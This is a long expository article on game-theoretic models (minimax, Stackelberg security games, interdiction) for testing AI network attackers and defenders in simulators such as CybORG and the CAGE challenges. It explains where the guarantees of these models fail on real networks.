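# Zero-sum attacker-defender games on networks as a model for testing AI agents, and where their minimax assumptions fail

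## Red and blue teams as players in a zero-sum game

A zero-sum attacker-defender game on a network is a mathematical model of a contest between an attacker trying to break into a set of connected computers and a defender trying to protect them. It defines the moves available to each side, assigns a number to every outcome, and counts whatever the attacker gains as the defender's loss. Researchers who train AI agents to attack or defend networks rely on this model when they set the two sides against each other in a simulator and reduce the result to one score.

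The mathematics dates from 1928, when John von Neumann proved the minimax theorem. The theorem appeals to testers because a defender that solves the game loses, on average, no more than a fixed amount against any attacker the model allows, including attackers that nobody has built yet. This guarantee carries over to a real network only if certain conditions hold, and AI defenders tend to break several of them.

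### The test and the simulator

The terms "red team" and "blue team" come from exercises between human teams. The US standards institute, NIST, defines them in its glossary entry *Red Team Blue Team Approach*. A red team is a group authorised to imitate an adversary's attack on an organisation. The blue team defends against these mock attacks over a significant period, in realistic operating conditions, under rules that a neutral white team referees. Both teams serve the owner, the person or organisation whose network is at stake and whose losses count. NIST says the red team's purpose is to improve the organisation's security, so the two teams are opponents only under the rules of the exercise.

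Expert red and blue teams are scarce. *Unified Emulation-Simulation Training Environment for Autonomous Cyber Agents* (2023) describes their contests as a "game" and cites the difficulty of scaling them up as a reason to automate both sides. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves by trial and error on a numerical reward. Agents can't learn this way against live intrusions on a working network, so they train elsewhere. In *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) write that they know of no defender in production whose response policy came from reinforcement learning, and that the evidence for such defenders comes almost entirely from simulators and small testbeds.

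Standen, Lucas and colleagues built the widely used simulator CybORG at Australia's defence research agency (*CybORG*, 2021). A scenario file sets which agents exist, what each may do, what each knows at the start and how to calculate its reward. At each step, every agent picks an action, the simulator updates the state of the machines, and each agent receives a reward and a partial view of the result. The same scenario can run on virtual machines. In a first trial, 21 attackers trained in the simulator made ten attempts each on virtual machines. They succeeded in 139 of the 210 attempts, though four attackers never succeeded.

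CybORG hosts the CAGE Challenges, a series of public contests for AI network defenders. The second challenge, for example, has a network of 13 hosts (staff workstations and servers) in three subnets, and the defender sees four bits of information about each host, according to *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026). *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) describes how the attacker starts with root access (full control) on one user's machine and tries to reach a server that keeps a factory running. To compromise another host, the attacker has to discover it, scan it for services, exploit a weakness in one of them and then escalate its access to root. Once it has root on the operational server, it can disrupt operations.

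The defender chooses one of 145 actions at each step. It can monitor the whole network for signs of intrusion, analyse a single host, or set up decoy services that waste the attacker's time. It can also remove an intruder that does not yet have root. If the intruder has root, the defender must restore the host to a known clean state, which works at any level of access.

Restoring a machine is the more drastic remedy. In TTCP's *CAGE Challenge 4*, a later contest from a defence research partnership, it takes five time steps, during which the simulated users of the network (called green agents) cannot work on the machine. The defender is penalised for their lost work. *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025), which uses language models as defenders in the same contest, describes the same penalty for blocking traffic that users need.

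All of this ends in a number. In CAGE Challenge 2, as Kiely and colleagues set it out, the defender's reward at each step is

$$R = -0.1\,(h-1) - s - r - 10\,d$$

where $h$ is the number of user hosts on which the attacker has root (less one for the foothold that the defender cannot remove), $s$ the number of servers in the same condition, $r$ is 1 if the defender restored a host and $d$ is 1 if the attacker disrupted the operational server. The best possible total is zero. Give the attacker the same number with its sign reversed and the simulator becomes a zero-sum game.

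Most simulators do not model the attacker as a player. Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026), drawing on a workshop of 25 specialists, report in *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* that the standard setup is a blue agent facing one or more attackers with fixed strategies. The attacker is then part of the environment, and the blue agent faces an optimisation problem with one decision-maker. The problem becomes a game when the attacker can also choose its strategy, taking the defender's into account.

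### Two machines and one monitor

A network of two machines is enough to define the terms. The database is worth 3 to the owner and the web server is worth 1, and the defender can monitor only one of them. The attacker picks one target without seeing which machine the defender has picked. The owner loses the target's value if it is unmonitored and nothing if it is monitored.

| Defender's loss | Attacker hits database | Attacker hits web server |
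|---|---|---|
| Defender monitors database | 0 | 1 |
| Defender monitors web server | 3 | 0 |

Each entry in the payoff matrix is the defender's loss, which is also the attacker's gain. Each row or column is a pure strategy, a complete plan of play with no randomness. In this game a plan is a single choice, but in a simulator it is a trained policy that specifies what the agent does after anything it might observe.

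No pair of pure strategies is stable. If the defender always monitors the database, the attacker does best to attack the web server. The defender should then monitor the web server, but that makes the database the better target, and the cycle repeats. The solution is a mixed strategy, which is a probability distribution from which the player draws the plan it will follow.

If the defender monitors the database with probability $p$, its expected loss is $3(1-p)$ from an attack on the database and $p$ from an attack on the web server. The best response of an attacker who knows $p$ is to attack the machine with the larger expected loss. Raising $p$ makes the database safer and the web server more exposed, so the larger of the two losses is smallest where they are equal. Setting $3(1-p)=p$ gives $p=3/4$, and the expected loss is then 3/4 whichever machine the attacker hits. This is the defender's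 minimax strategy, the mixture whose worst-case expected loss is smallest. The worst-case expected loss is 1 if the defender always monitors the database and 3/2 if it picks a machine by tossing a fair coin.

If the attacker hits the database with probability $q$, the defender expects to lose $1-q$ by monitoring the database and $3q$ by monitoring the web server, and will choose the option with the smaller loss. The attacker makes that smaller loss as large as possible by setting $1-q=3q$, so $q=1/4$ and the expected loss is again 3/4. The attacker aims three quarters of its attacks at the web server, the less valuable machine, because if it attacked the database more often, the defender would always monitor the database and the expected loss would drop below 3/4.

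The two mixtures form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side gains by changing only its own strategy. The value of the game is 3/4, the highest expected payoff the attacker can guarantee and the lowest to which the defender can limit the attacker. For machines worth $a$ and $b$, the same algebra gives $p=a/(a+b)$, $q=b/(a+b)$ and a value of $ab/(a+b)$.

The support of a mixture is the set of plans that have positive probability in it, and it need not include every available plan. If the network also had a printer worth 1/2, the defender should never monitor it, because attacking it would gain the attacker less than the 3/4 available elsewhere. So neither attacking nor monitoring the printer would be in a player's support.

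Exploitability measures how much a player could gain by switching to a best response, which is zero for both players at equilibrium. Suppose both sides choose by tossing a fair coin, so the expected loss is 1. The attacker could raise it to 3/2 by always hitting the database, and the defender could cut it to 1/2 by always monitoring the database, so each side could gain 1/2. The game's value must lie between these two losses, 1/2 and 3/2. A tester who can compute both best responses can therefore tell how far a pair of strategies could be from equilibrium without knowing the value.

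### Why the two calculations meet

The defender's calculation and the attacker's both ended at 3/4, and the minimax theorem makes this a general fact. Write $L(x,y)$ for the defender's expected loss when the defender plays mixture $x$ and the attacker plays mixture $y$. Von Neumann proved that in any two-player zero-sum game with finitely many pure strategies

$$\min_x \max_y L(x,y) \;=\; \max_y \min_x L(x,y).$$

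On the left, the defender picks its mixture first and the attacker replies with a best response. On the right, the order is reversed. Half of the claim is easy to prove. If the defender has a mixture that never loses more than $v$, and the attacker has one that never gains less than $u$, then playing them against each other shows that $u$ cannot exceed $v$. It is harder to prove that the smallest such $v$ equals the largest such $u$.

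*Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality* (von Stengel, 2022) sets out the standard modern proof, which uses linear programming, the theory of optimising a linear quantity under linear constraints. The defender looks for probabilities $x$ and the smallest number $v$ such that every pure attack causes an expected loss of at most $v$. Mixed attacks need no constraints of their own, because the expected loss from a mixture is a weighted average of the losses from pure attacks and cannot exceed the largest. The attacker looks for probabilities $y$ and the largest number $u$ such that every pure defence has an expected loss of at least $u$. These two problems are duals, with each constraint in one corresponding to a variable in the other. By the strong duality theorem, two dual programs that both have feasible solutions have the same optimum. Both programs here have feasible solutions, because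 any probabilities satisfy the constraints if $v$ is high enough and $u$ low enough, so $u=v$.

In the two-machine game the duality is visible by hand. Weight the cost of an attack on the database by 1/4 and the cost of an attack on the web server by 3/4, and the sum is

$$\tfrac14\cdot 3(1-p) + \tfrac34\cdot p = \tfrac34$$

for every $p$. No choice of $p$ can push both costs below 3/4, because their weighted average never moves. The weights are the attacker's equilibrium probabilities. So the attacker's optimal mixture doubles as a proof that the defender cannot do better.

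Von Neumann suspected that the minimax theorem and the duality theorem of linear programming were equivalent. When George Dantzig explained his early ideas on linear programming to him in October 1947, von Neumann responded with a lecture on duality. Deriving duality from minimax proved harder than people had assumed, and von Stengel repairs a known gap in Dantzig's proof. For security games, we need only the derivation of minimax from duality given here.

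A simulator with a fixed number of steps and finite lists of observations and actions has finitely many complete plans, so the minimax theorem applies and the game has a value. That value is hard to find because there are so many plans. The defender in CAGE Challenge 2 sees 52 bits, which can take $2^{52}$ values, or about 4.5 quadrillion. A defender with no memory, which maps each observation to one of 145 actions, could follow any of $145^{2^{52}}$ rules. Many of these rules differ only on observations that never occur, but the payoff table would still be too large to write out.

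### What this offers a tester

The defender that monitors the database with probability 3/4 has an expected loss of at most 3/4 against any attacker in the model, even one that knows this probability. In von Stengel's formulation, the opponent may know the probabilities but not the plan that the player has drawn. An owner could therefore publish the defender's design without weakening this guarantee, provided the random draw stays secret.

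A test against a fixed attacker can rank a more exploitable defender first. One of the scripted attackers in CAGE Challenge 2 heads for the operational server by the shortest route, and its counterpart here would always hit the database. Against that attacker, a defender that always monitors the database loses nothing, while the minimax defender loses 3/4 on average. But the database defender is more exploitable, because it loses 1 to an attacker that always hits the web server, while the minimax defender still loses 3/4 on average. Kiely and colleagues report the same pattern in their contest, where defenders trained against a single attacker did poorly against the others.

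The minimax defender loses 3/4 on average against every attacker in this game, so it gains nothing when an attacker foolishly hits the database every time. The guarantee also covers only the average loss. When both sides play their equilibrium mixtures, the owner loses the full 3 in one round out of sixteen. An owner who could not survive that loss would need a payoff table that counts it as more than 3.

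Mixed strategies also remove the advantage of moving second. With pure strategies, the defender in the two-machine game loses 1 if it has to show its choice first and nothing if the attacker has to show first. Once both sides can randomise, the defender loses 3/4 in either order. Shah concludes in lecture notes that in a zero-sum game it makes no difference which player commits first, or whether they commit together. (Stackelberg security games, where the defender commits first, are most useful when the payoffs are not exactly opposed.) A tester can therefore publish a defender and invite attacks on it, or train both sides at once, and the theoretical benchmark is the same.

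A game may also have several equilibria, and players must then choose which to aim for. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium, whether or not it is zero-sum, and gave an example of the trouble that several can cause. Two players each choose between two options. If their choices match, both get 1. If not, both lose 10. Both ways of matching are equilibria, but players who aim for different ones get the worst outcome.

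Zero-sum games don't have this problem. Nash showed that their equilibria are interchangeable, so combining the defender's strategy from one equilibrium with the attacker's strategy from another also gives an equilibrium. A year earlier, in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, he had noted that all equilibria of such a game give the players the same expected payoffs. Both properties hold because a pair of strategies is an equilibrium exactly when each is minimax optimal, as lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh (2026) prove, and any optimal defence against any optimal attack yields the value of the game. In testing, one laboratory could therefore solve for the attacker and another for the defender, without agreeing on anything but the game.

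### What the guarantee needs

Applied to a real network, the argument above rests on five conditions.

- The payoffs are exactly opposed. CAGE Challenge 2 charges the defender a point for restoring a host. Reverse the sign and the attacker earns a point for every restoration it provokes, so an attacker trained on that score has a reason to set off false alarms. A thief looking for customer records gets nothing out of a reinstalled laptop.

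- The payoffs state the owner's losses. The theorem bounds whatever number is in the table, and designers can get the number wrong. Hicks and colleagues warn that a reward function may treat restoring a user's machine and restoring an operational server as equivalent, which the flat charge in CAGE Challenge 2 does. Rice and colleagues found that the simulator behind CAGE Challenge 4 charges a point per restoration that the published reward tables leave out.

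- The list of moves is complete. An attack with no column in the table has no constraint in the linear program, and the value puts no limit on what it costs. Standen and colleagues point out that the set of possible actions keeps changing as security research advances. Hicks and colleagues add that adversaries often exploit the very assumptions that designers made when they set a system up.

- Each side is a single player that can randomise and remember. The defender has to draw its plan unpredictably, then carry it out over the whole run in the light of what it saw earlier. This is less automatic than it sounds. Standen and colleagues gave their trained attacker a memory component because it could not learn an effective policy without one, and CAGE Challenge 4 splits the defence among five agents, some of which can pass each other only 8-bit messages.

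- Someone can find the best responses. In the two-machine game, checking a defender's worst case means comparing two numbers. In a simulator the tester has to search for the worst case, usually by training an attacker, and an attacker that has missed the defender's weakness produces the same reassuring score as a defender that has none.

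## Defenders who commit first: Stackelberg security games

To train an attacker against a finished defender, the developer freezes the defender's policy, and the attacker can study it before settling on a plan. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower sees it and best-responds. The order of moves can change both the defender's best strategy and the owner's losses, unless the payoffs are exactly opposed and the defender can randomise. Most of the results on the size of these changes come from research on guarding airports.

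### Targets, resources and schedules

*Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2011) analyses the model behind two systems that US security agencies deployed. ARMOR chooses where police at Los Angeles airport set up road checkpoints and which terminals their dogs patrol. IRIS assigns armed air marshals to flights.

A security game has a set of targets and a defender with a limited number of resources, such as patrols. Each resource can cover one schedule, which is a set of targets that it covers together. A dog covers one terminal, so its schedules contain a single target. An air marshal who flies out has to fly back, so a marshal's schedule is usually a pair of flights. The attacker picks one target $t$. The defender's payoff is $U_d^c(t)$ if a resource covers the target and $U_d^u(t)$ if none does, and the attacker's payoffs are $U_a^c(t)$ and $U_a^u(t)$. These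 are payoffs rather than losses, so each side wants more. The model requires only that covering a target helps the defender and hurts the attacker when an attack comes there:

$$\Delta U_d(t)=U_d^c(t)-U_d^u(t)>0, \qquad \Delta U_a(t)=U_a^u(t)-U_a^c(t)>0.$$

The two sides may value the targets quite differently, so the game is usually general-sum.

A mixed strategy for the defender is a probability distribution over assignments of resources to schedules. Because the attacker hits a single target, expected payoffs depend only on the probability $c_i$ that each target $t_i$ is covered. An attack on $t_i$ gives the defender an expected payoff of $c_iU_d^c(t_i)+(1-c_i)U_d^u(t_i)$. For example, a defender that covers either targets 1 and 2 or targets 2 and 3, with equal probability, has coverage probabilities of 1/2, 1 and 1/2. The network with a database and a web server is a security game with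 two targets and one resource.

### What a defender can gain by committing

The standard solution for these games is the strong Stackelberg equilibrium. The defender commits to the mixed strategy that is best for it, given that the attacker will see the probabilities and best-respond. If several responses are equally good for the attacker, it picks the one that is best for the defender. Without this tie-breaking rule, a best commitment may not exist.

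Korzhyk and colleagues show the value of commitment with a small game that is not about security. Each cell lists the leader's payoff first, then the follower's.

| | Follower plays c | Follower plays d |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays a | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Leader plays b | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both players move at once, the leader plays a, which gives the leader 1 more than b whatever the follower does. The follower expects this and plays c, so the leader gets 1. A leader who publicly commits to b gets 2, because the follower then prefers d. Committing to a coin toss between a and b is better still. The follower's expected payoff is then 1/2 from either reply, and the follower breaks the tie by playing d, so the leader gets an average of 2.5 from payoffs of 3 and 2.

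The commitment must be binding because once the follower has chosen d, the leader would rather play a and collect 3, and a follower who suspected this would go back to c. A frozen policy therefore counts as a commitment only if the attacker faces the same behaviour it studied. This is uncertain for an AI defender, which may behave differently once deployed.

With this tie-breaking rule, committing never leaves the leader worse off than in a Nash equilibrium. The leader could commit to its Nash strategy, and the follower's best response would be at least as good for the leader as the one in the equilibrium. An attacker who can see the defender's committed probabilities also doesn't need to know the defender's payoffs, which it would need in a simultaneous game to work out the defence. The defender, however, must know the attacker's payoffs.

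### The zero-sum game inside a security game

Security games are usually general-sum, but Korzhyk and colleagues prove that the defender's Nash strategies are the same as in a corresponding zero-sum game. That game keeps the attacker's payoffs and sets the defender's to the negatives of the attacker's.

Suppose the attacker hits target $t_i$ with probability $a_i$. If the defender moves from coverage $c'$ to coverage $c$, its expected payoff in the original game changes by $\sum_i a_i(c_i-c'_i)\,\Delta U_d(t_i)$. In the zero-sum copy, $\Delta U_a$ takes the place of $\Delta U_d$. To make up for that, multiply each of the attacker's probabilities by the ratio $r_i=\Delta U_d(t_i)/\Delta U_a(t_i)$, then scale them all by one factor $\lambda$ so that they again add up to one:

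$$\bar a_i=\lambda\, r_i\, a_i.$$

The change in the defender's payoff in the copy is then $\lambda$ times the change in the original, so the defender ranks its strategies in the same order in both games. The attacker is also still playing a best response, because its payoffs are the same in both games and the new weights fall on the same targets as before, which were all equally good for it. So every Nash equilibrium of one game matches an equilibrium of the other in which the defender plays the same strategy.

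The defender's Nash strategies are therefore exactly its minimax strategies, which minimize the attacker's best possible gain. Equilibria are also interchangeable, as in zero-sum games, so the defender need not guess which one the attacker will play. Unlike in zero-sum games, however, the defender's expected payoff can vary between equilibria, although the attacker's is the same in all of them. In one example, the defender gets 1 in one equilibrium and 2/3 in another while playing the same strategy in both.

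Suppose that in the two-machine network the owner's losses are still 3 for the database and 1 for the web server, but the attacker wants a machine from which to send spam, so it values the web server at 3 and the database at 1. The zero-sum copy uses the attacker's values, so the defender should monitor the database with probability 1/4 and the web server with probability 3/4. The attacker then gains 3/4 on average from either machine. The owner loses 1/4 on average if the attacker hits the web server and 9/4 if it hits the database. In the Nash equilibrium, the attacker hits the database a quarter of the time, and the owner's average loss is 3/4. This minimax strategy therefore limits the attacker's gain, but that limit applies to the owner's loss only if the loss equals the gain.

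### When it is safe not to know whether the attacker is watching

A defender often can't tell whether an attacker has observed its strategy. Korzhyk and colleagues found that this doesn't matter if every subset of a schedule is also a schedule, so a patrol that can cover two targets can also cover either one alone. Under this condition, every Stackelberg strategy for the defender is also a Nash strategy. The defender can therefore commit to a Stackelberg strategy and still be playing a best response to an attacker who saw nothing and plays its equilibrium strategy.

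The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the defender's best commitment let the attacker gain more than the minimax level. A minimax strategy must then give more coverage to every target that ties as the attacker's best option, since nothing else would lower the attacker's gain there. Starting from that minimax strategy, the defender can reduce coverage of those targets until they are the attacker's best options again, at a gain only just above the minimax level. The attacker now chooses among the same targets as before, but each has more coverage than under the original commitment, so the defender is better off, which contradicts the assumption that the original commitment was best. Reducing the coverage requires the condition, because the defender has to reduce it on one target without affecting the others.

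The airport police meet the condition because each of their schedules covers a single target, but the air marshals do not. A marshal could in principle leave one leg of a trip unprotected by flying it as an ordinary passenger, but would have to commit to not intervening in a hijacking, and the attacker would have to believe that commitment. A sensor on the link into a subnet raises a similar difficulty because it covers every host behind that link.

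Fixed schedules can make the two solutions differ greatly. In the following game from the same paper, the defender has one resource, which covers either targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4.

| Payoff if covered / uncovered | Target 1 | Target 2 | Targets 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender | 10 / 9 | −2 / −3 | 1 / 0 |
| Attacker | 2 / 5 | 3 / 4 | 0 / 1 |

The attacker never has a reason to hit target 3 or 4. In the simultaneous game, the defender therefore always covers targets 1 and 2, the attacker hits target 2, and the defender gets −2. A defender that commits first does better by covering that pair only half the time. The attacker then expects 3.5 from either target 1 or target 2 and breaks the tie by hitting target 1, which gives the defender 9.5. The other half of the time, the defender patrols targets that nobody will attack, to keep target 1 attractive.

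This plan works only if the attacker sees it. An attacker who assumes the defender is playing the Nash defence will hit target 2, and the committed defender then gets −2.5. So a red agent that knows less about the defender can do more damage. In a zero-sum game, by contrast, a fully informed attacker always does at least as much damage as an ignorant one.

### Ties that decide the outcome

The best commitment in each of these examples leaves the attacker indifferent, so the defender's payoff depends on which target the attacker then chooses. The usual justification for the tie-breaking rule is that the defender can adjust its probabilities very slightly to make the attacker strictly prefer the target that is better for the defender. *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games* (Guo, Gan and colleagues, 2018) shows that fixed schedules can make this impossible. In its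 example with four targets and one resource, the strong Stackelberg equilibrium gives the defender −1/3 under the tie-breaking rule, but no nearby strategy makes the attacker prefer the required target. A small adjustment can guarantee the defender at most −2/3, while a quite different commitment can guarantee very nearly −1/2.

They then generated 50 random games in each of ten settings, with 400 to 800 targets and three or five resources. Depending on the setting, the defender's equilibrium payoff was higher than she could guarantee in 18% to 38% of the games. In 4% to 14%, a different commitment would have guaranteed her more than the equilibrium commitment did. The problem disappears when every subset of a schedule is also a schedule, provided the convenient target has some cover to remove.

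Even where a small adjustment works, the result is fragile. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, call a strong Stackelberg equilibrium unstable if the follower has another best response that leaves the leader worse off. They prove that if both players' payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, the leader's best commitment is, with probability one, unique and either pure and stable or mixed and unstable.

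The proof divides the leader's possible commitments into flat-sided regions (polytopes), one for each reply that could be the follower's best response. The leader's payoff is linear across each region, so it peaks at a corner. A corner that involves randomisation lies where two regions meet, so the follower is indifferent between two replies. The leader's payoffs from those replies are separate random numbers, and the probability that they are equal is zero. In the game with the 2.5 payoff, which is an instance of an example that Bulinski and colleagues work through, the leader gets 0.5 if the follower breaks the tie the other way.

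They also bound how often the damage is small. When the leader's payoffs are drawn uniformly between $-W$ and $W$, the probability that the best commitment is mixed and the follower's choice among tied replies changes the leader's payoff by at most $\Delta$ is of order $\Delta/W$. So with high probability, either the best commitment is pure or the leader loses a lot when the follower breaks the tie unfavorably.

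In a security game, an attack on the database does the same damage whichever other machine the defender was watching, so in larger games the payoff table repeats entries that a random draw would make different. The theorem assumes random payoffs, so it doesn't strictly cover those games. Ties are still common in them because, as Guo and colleagues explain, algorithms that avoid over- or under-protecting any target mostly produce tied solutions.

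With the attacker who wants a spam server, a small error about the attacker's values can greatly increase the owner's loss. The owner's best commitment is to monitor the database with probability 1/4, for a loss of 1/4 if the attacker, who is indifferent between the targets, chooses the web server. Raising the probability to 0.26 makes the attacker strictly prefer the web server and raises the loss only to 0.26. But if the attacker values the database at 1.1 rather than 1, it will attack the database instead and the owner will lose 2.22. Monitoring the database with probability 0.35 raises the loss to 0.35, but the attacker will then prefer the web server unless it values the database at more than about 1.6. Bulinski and colleagues recommend this kind of caution, in which the leader plans for a follower who may choose any nearly optimal reply, including the one that is worst for the leader.

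This fragility does not arise in a true zero-sum game. Two replies that give the attacker the same payoff also give the defender the same payoff, so every strong Stackelberg equilibrium is stable.

### What the red agent may see

From these results, testers can predict that in a test with zero-sum scoring, letting the red agent study the blue policy should not change a minimax defender's worst loss, but should expose the weaknesses of any other defender. Suppose the two machines are again worth 3 and 1 to both sides, and the attacker watches the defender for some number of rounds, treats the observed frequencies as the true probabilities, and best-responds. The expected losses are then as follows.

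| Rounds observed | Defender that tosses a fair coin | Minimax defender |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 1.31 | 0.75 |
| 9 | 1.41 | 0.75 |
| Unlimited | 1.50 | 0.75 |

In a larger game, a minimax defender's loss may also rise with the number of queries, because an ignorant attacker may start with poor attacks. But the loss can't rise above the value of the game.

A defender that knew its attacker had seen little could try to exploit the gaps in that attacker's knowledge. Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia (2014), in *Lazy Defenders Are Almost Optimal Against Diligent Attackers*, calculate what it gives up by planning for a fully informed attacker instead. In a zero-sum security game with payoffs between −1 and 1, where each of $m$ resources covers at most $d$ targets and the attacker makes $k$ observations, the cost is at most of order

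$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(mdk)}{k}}.$$

With one resource, one target per schedule and 1,000 observations, the proof bounds the loss at about 0.17, regardless of the number of targets. The bound is weak for very small $k$, and the paper includes games with many resources or large schedules in which the loss approaches 1/2. Planning for full information is a sensible default against a red agent that trains over many thousands of runs against a frozen policy.

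The result fails in general-sum games, again because of ties. In one counterexample, the usual Stackelberg strategy leaves the attacker indifferent between two targets, so sampling noise decides which one it attacks, however many observations it makes. A defender that shifts its probabilities slightly, so that the attacker clearly prefers one target, gains nearly 1/2.

Korzhyk and colleagues suggest that a defender who doesn't know whether the attacker is informed should assign a probability to that possibility. At probability one, the solution is the Stackelberg strategy, and at zero it is a Nash strategy. A strategy that is both remains an equilibrium choice at every probability in between. Where the two differ, the solution at an intermediate probability may be neither. A tester who reports only a "black-box" result has measured only one end of this range of probabilities.

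If an attacker on the two-machine network sees the random draw, and not just the probabilities, it knows which machine the defender is monitoring today and hits the other one. The minimax defender then loses 1 three quarters of the time and 3 otherwise, an average of 3/2, which is double the value of the game. The defender would do better to always monitor the database, which limits the loss to 1.

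Leaking the status of a single target can raise the defender's loss. *Security Games with Information Leakage* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2015) describes a zero-sum game with four targets and two resources. Without a leak, the best coverage probabilities are 2/3, 2/3, 1/3 and 1/3, and the defender's expected loss is zero. Suppose the attacker can see whether target 1 is covered. If the defender produces those probabilities by covering either targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4, the leak reveals the whole assignment and the loss rises to 4/3. Spreading the same probabilities over all six pairs of targets cuts the loss to 8/9. The defender does best by changing the probabilities and always covering target 1, so that the attacker learns nothing from the leak, and the loss is then 1/3. Leakage also makes the best strategy harder to find, because the loss depends on which targets are covered together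 as well as on each target's coverage probability. Some correlation between targets is unavoidable, as *Mitigating the Curse of Correlation in Security Games by Entropy Maximization* (Xu, Dughmi and colleagues) points out.

The seed for a run's random draws therefore has to stay secret, even from a red agent that has the blue agent's weights. The red agent may also learn the draw if it can probe a running instance and then attack that same instance. A blue agent that always takes its top-rated action makes no random draws, so anyone with its weights can predict its response to any observation. An intruder who controls a host may also see whether monitoring software is running on it. The game should include such leaks among the attacker's observations so that the defender can plan for them.

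### Attackers who hit several hosts

Every result proved so far about general-sum security games assumes that the attacker hits one target, but an intruder inside a network usually attacks more than one. Korzhyk and colleagues extend the model to an attacker who hits several targets at once, with payoffs that add up. Much of the reassurance from the single-target results is then lost. In this example, the defender has one resource, which can cover any single target.

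| If covered / uncovered | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender's loss | 10 / 11 | 0 / 3 | 0 / 3 |
| Attacker's gain | 1 / 3 | 0 / 2 | 0 / 2 |

Against a single attack, the Stackelberg and Nash strategies both cover target 1 with probability 2/3 and each of the others with probability 1/6. The Stackelberg strategy stays the same against two attacks. The attacker is indifferent between the three targets and hits targets 2 and 3, so the defender loses 5. Covering target 1 is valuable as a deterrent, but in the simultaneous game it can't deter the attacker, who doesn't know about it. The defender therefore leaves target 1 uncovered, because covering it saves only 1 if it is attacked, while covering either of the others saves 3. The attacker then always hits target 1 and one of the other two, and the defender loses 12.5.

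The link to the zero-sum game also fails here. An attacker with one attack randomises only among equally good targets, so reweighting its probabilities doesn't lower its payoff. With two attacks, it can hit the best target for certain and randomise the target of the other, and reweighting would make it attack the best target with probability below 1. As a result, the Nash defence in this game isn't minimax. It lets the attacker gain 4, while the Stackelberg strategy would limit it to 10/3.

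Korzhyk and colleagues tested how often a defender's Stackelberg strategy is also a Nash equilibrium strategy. They varied the number of attacks, the number of defensive resources, and the size and number of schedules. For each combination of settings, they generated 1,000 random games with ten targets and whole-number payoffs from −10 to 10. They computed a Stackelberg strategy for each game, then used a linear program to search for an attacker strategy that would form a Nash equilibrium with it. With one attack and single-target schedules, the search always succeeded, as the theorem requires. With one attack and schedules of two or three targets, it failed in fewer than 6% of games, and in none once there were enough schedules. With two or three attacks, it failed in many games across a wide range of the other settings. Because the payoffs were random, these rates may not match those of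 real networks, but they suggest that the number of attacks matters much more than the shape of the schedules.

The best commitment is also harder to compute when the attacker can make several attacks. Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr (2011) proved in *Security Games with Multiple Attacker Resources* that the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves it in time polynomial in the size of the game. Nash equilibria are easier to compute. For single-target schedules, Clanin and Bhattacharya (2022) give an algorithm in *Additive Security Games* that finds one in time that grows with the cube of the number of targets.

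If a simulator scores the attacker with exactly the defender's loss, Stackelberg, Nash and minimax defences coincide regardless of the number of attacks, because the minimax theorem covers any finite list of plans, including plans that compromise every host on the network. A tester can't assume that a defence designed for an attacker who observes it first will also suit one who doesn't when the scores are not exactly opposed.

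Adding up the damage host by host is a further simplification. Wang and Shroff (2017), in *Security Game with Non-additive Utilities and Multiple Attacker Resources*, give the example of two nodes where losing either one does little harm, but losing both cuts the network in two. The nodes' individual coverage probabilities aren't enough to describe a defence against an attack on both. A defender that protects exactly one node, chosen at random, covers each with probability 1/2 and never loses both. A defender that protects both nodes half the time and neither the other half has the same coverage probabilities, but the attack splits its network half the time.

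Intrusions depend on such links between machines. CAGE Challenge 2 adds up penalties for the hosts and servers that the attacker controls, but the attacker can reach the operational server only through other machines, so its choice is closer to picking a route than picking a target.

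## Blocking paths through a network: interdiction games

An intruder with access to one machine has to find a route through the network to its target, and the defender has to decide which links to watch or close. Operations researchers call this problem interdiction, and they call the intruder the evader and the defender the interdictor.

In a computer network, the interdictor is usually the defender. The roles swap when the attacker wants to disrupt a service rather than break in, because the attacker then cuts links while the owner tries to get traffic through. The same theorems apply to both cases, but "attacker" can mean either player in this literature.

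### One route and one inspection

Washburn and Wood (1995), in *Two-Person Zero-Sum Games for Network Interdiction*, modelled attempts to intercept drugs on the rivers, roads and air routes of Latin America and the Caribbean. The evader picks a path between two points, and the inspector picks one link for a checkpoint. If the path includes that link, the inspector detects the evader with a known probability that can vary by link. The inspector tries to maximize the probability of detection and the evader tries to minimize it, so the game is zero-sum.

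Suppose three routes with no link in common lead from an infected laptop to a database, and an inspection never fails. An inspector that always watches the same route catches nobody, because the attacker takes another. An inspector that picks a route at random catches the attacker with probability 1/3, whichever route the attacker takes. The attacker can also pick a route at random, and then no choice of link gives the inspector more than a 1/3 chance. If the owner loses 1 whenever the attacker gets through, the value of the game is 2/3.

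The number three matters here because it is the size of the smallest cut. A cut is a set of links whose removal leaves no path from the entry point to the target. If the smallest cut has $r$ links, an inspector that checks one of them at random catches the attacker with probability at least $1/r$, since every path crosses the cut. By Menger's theorem (1927), the network also has $r$ paths with no link in common. An attacker that picks one of these paths at random is caught with probability at most $1/r$, because any single link lies on at most one of them. *Adversary Games in Secure/Reliable Network Routing* (Calinescu, Kapoor and colleagues, 2012) gives this solution as an algorithm for the reversed game, in which the owner routes traffic and the attacker taps a link.

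The number of routes can be very large without affecting the inspector's chance of catching the intruder. An intruder that has to pass through 20 stages in a row, with two parallel links at each stage, has more than a million routes. The smallest cut still has two links, so the inspector catches the intruder half the time. Washburn and Wood showed that network-flow methods find both sides' optimal strategies in polynomial time, without listing the routes.

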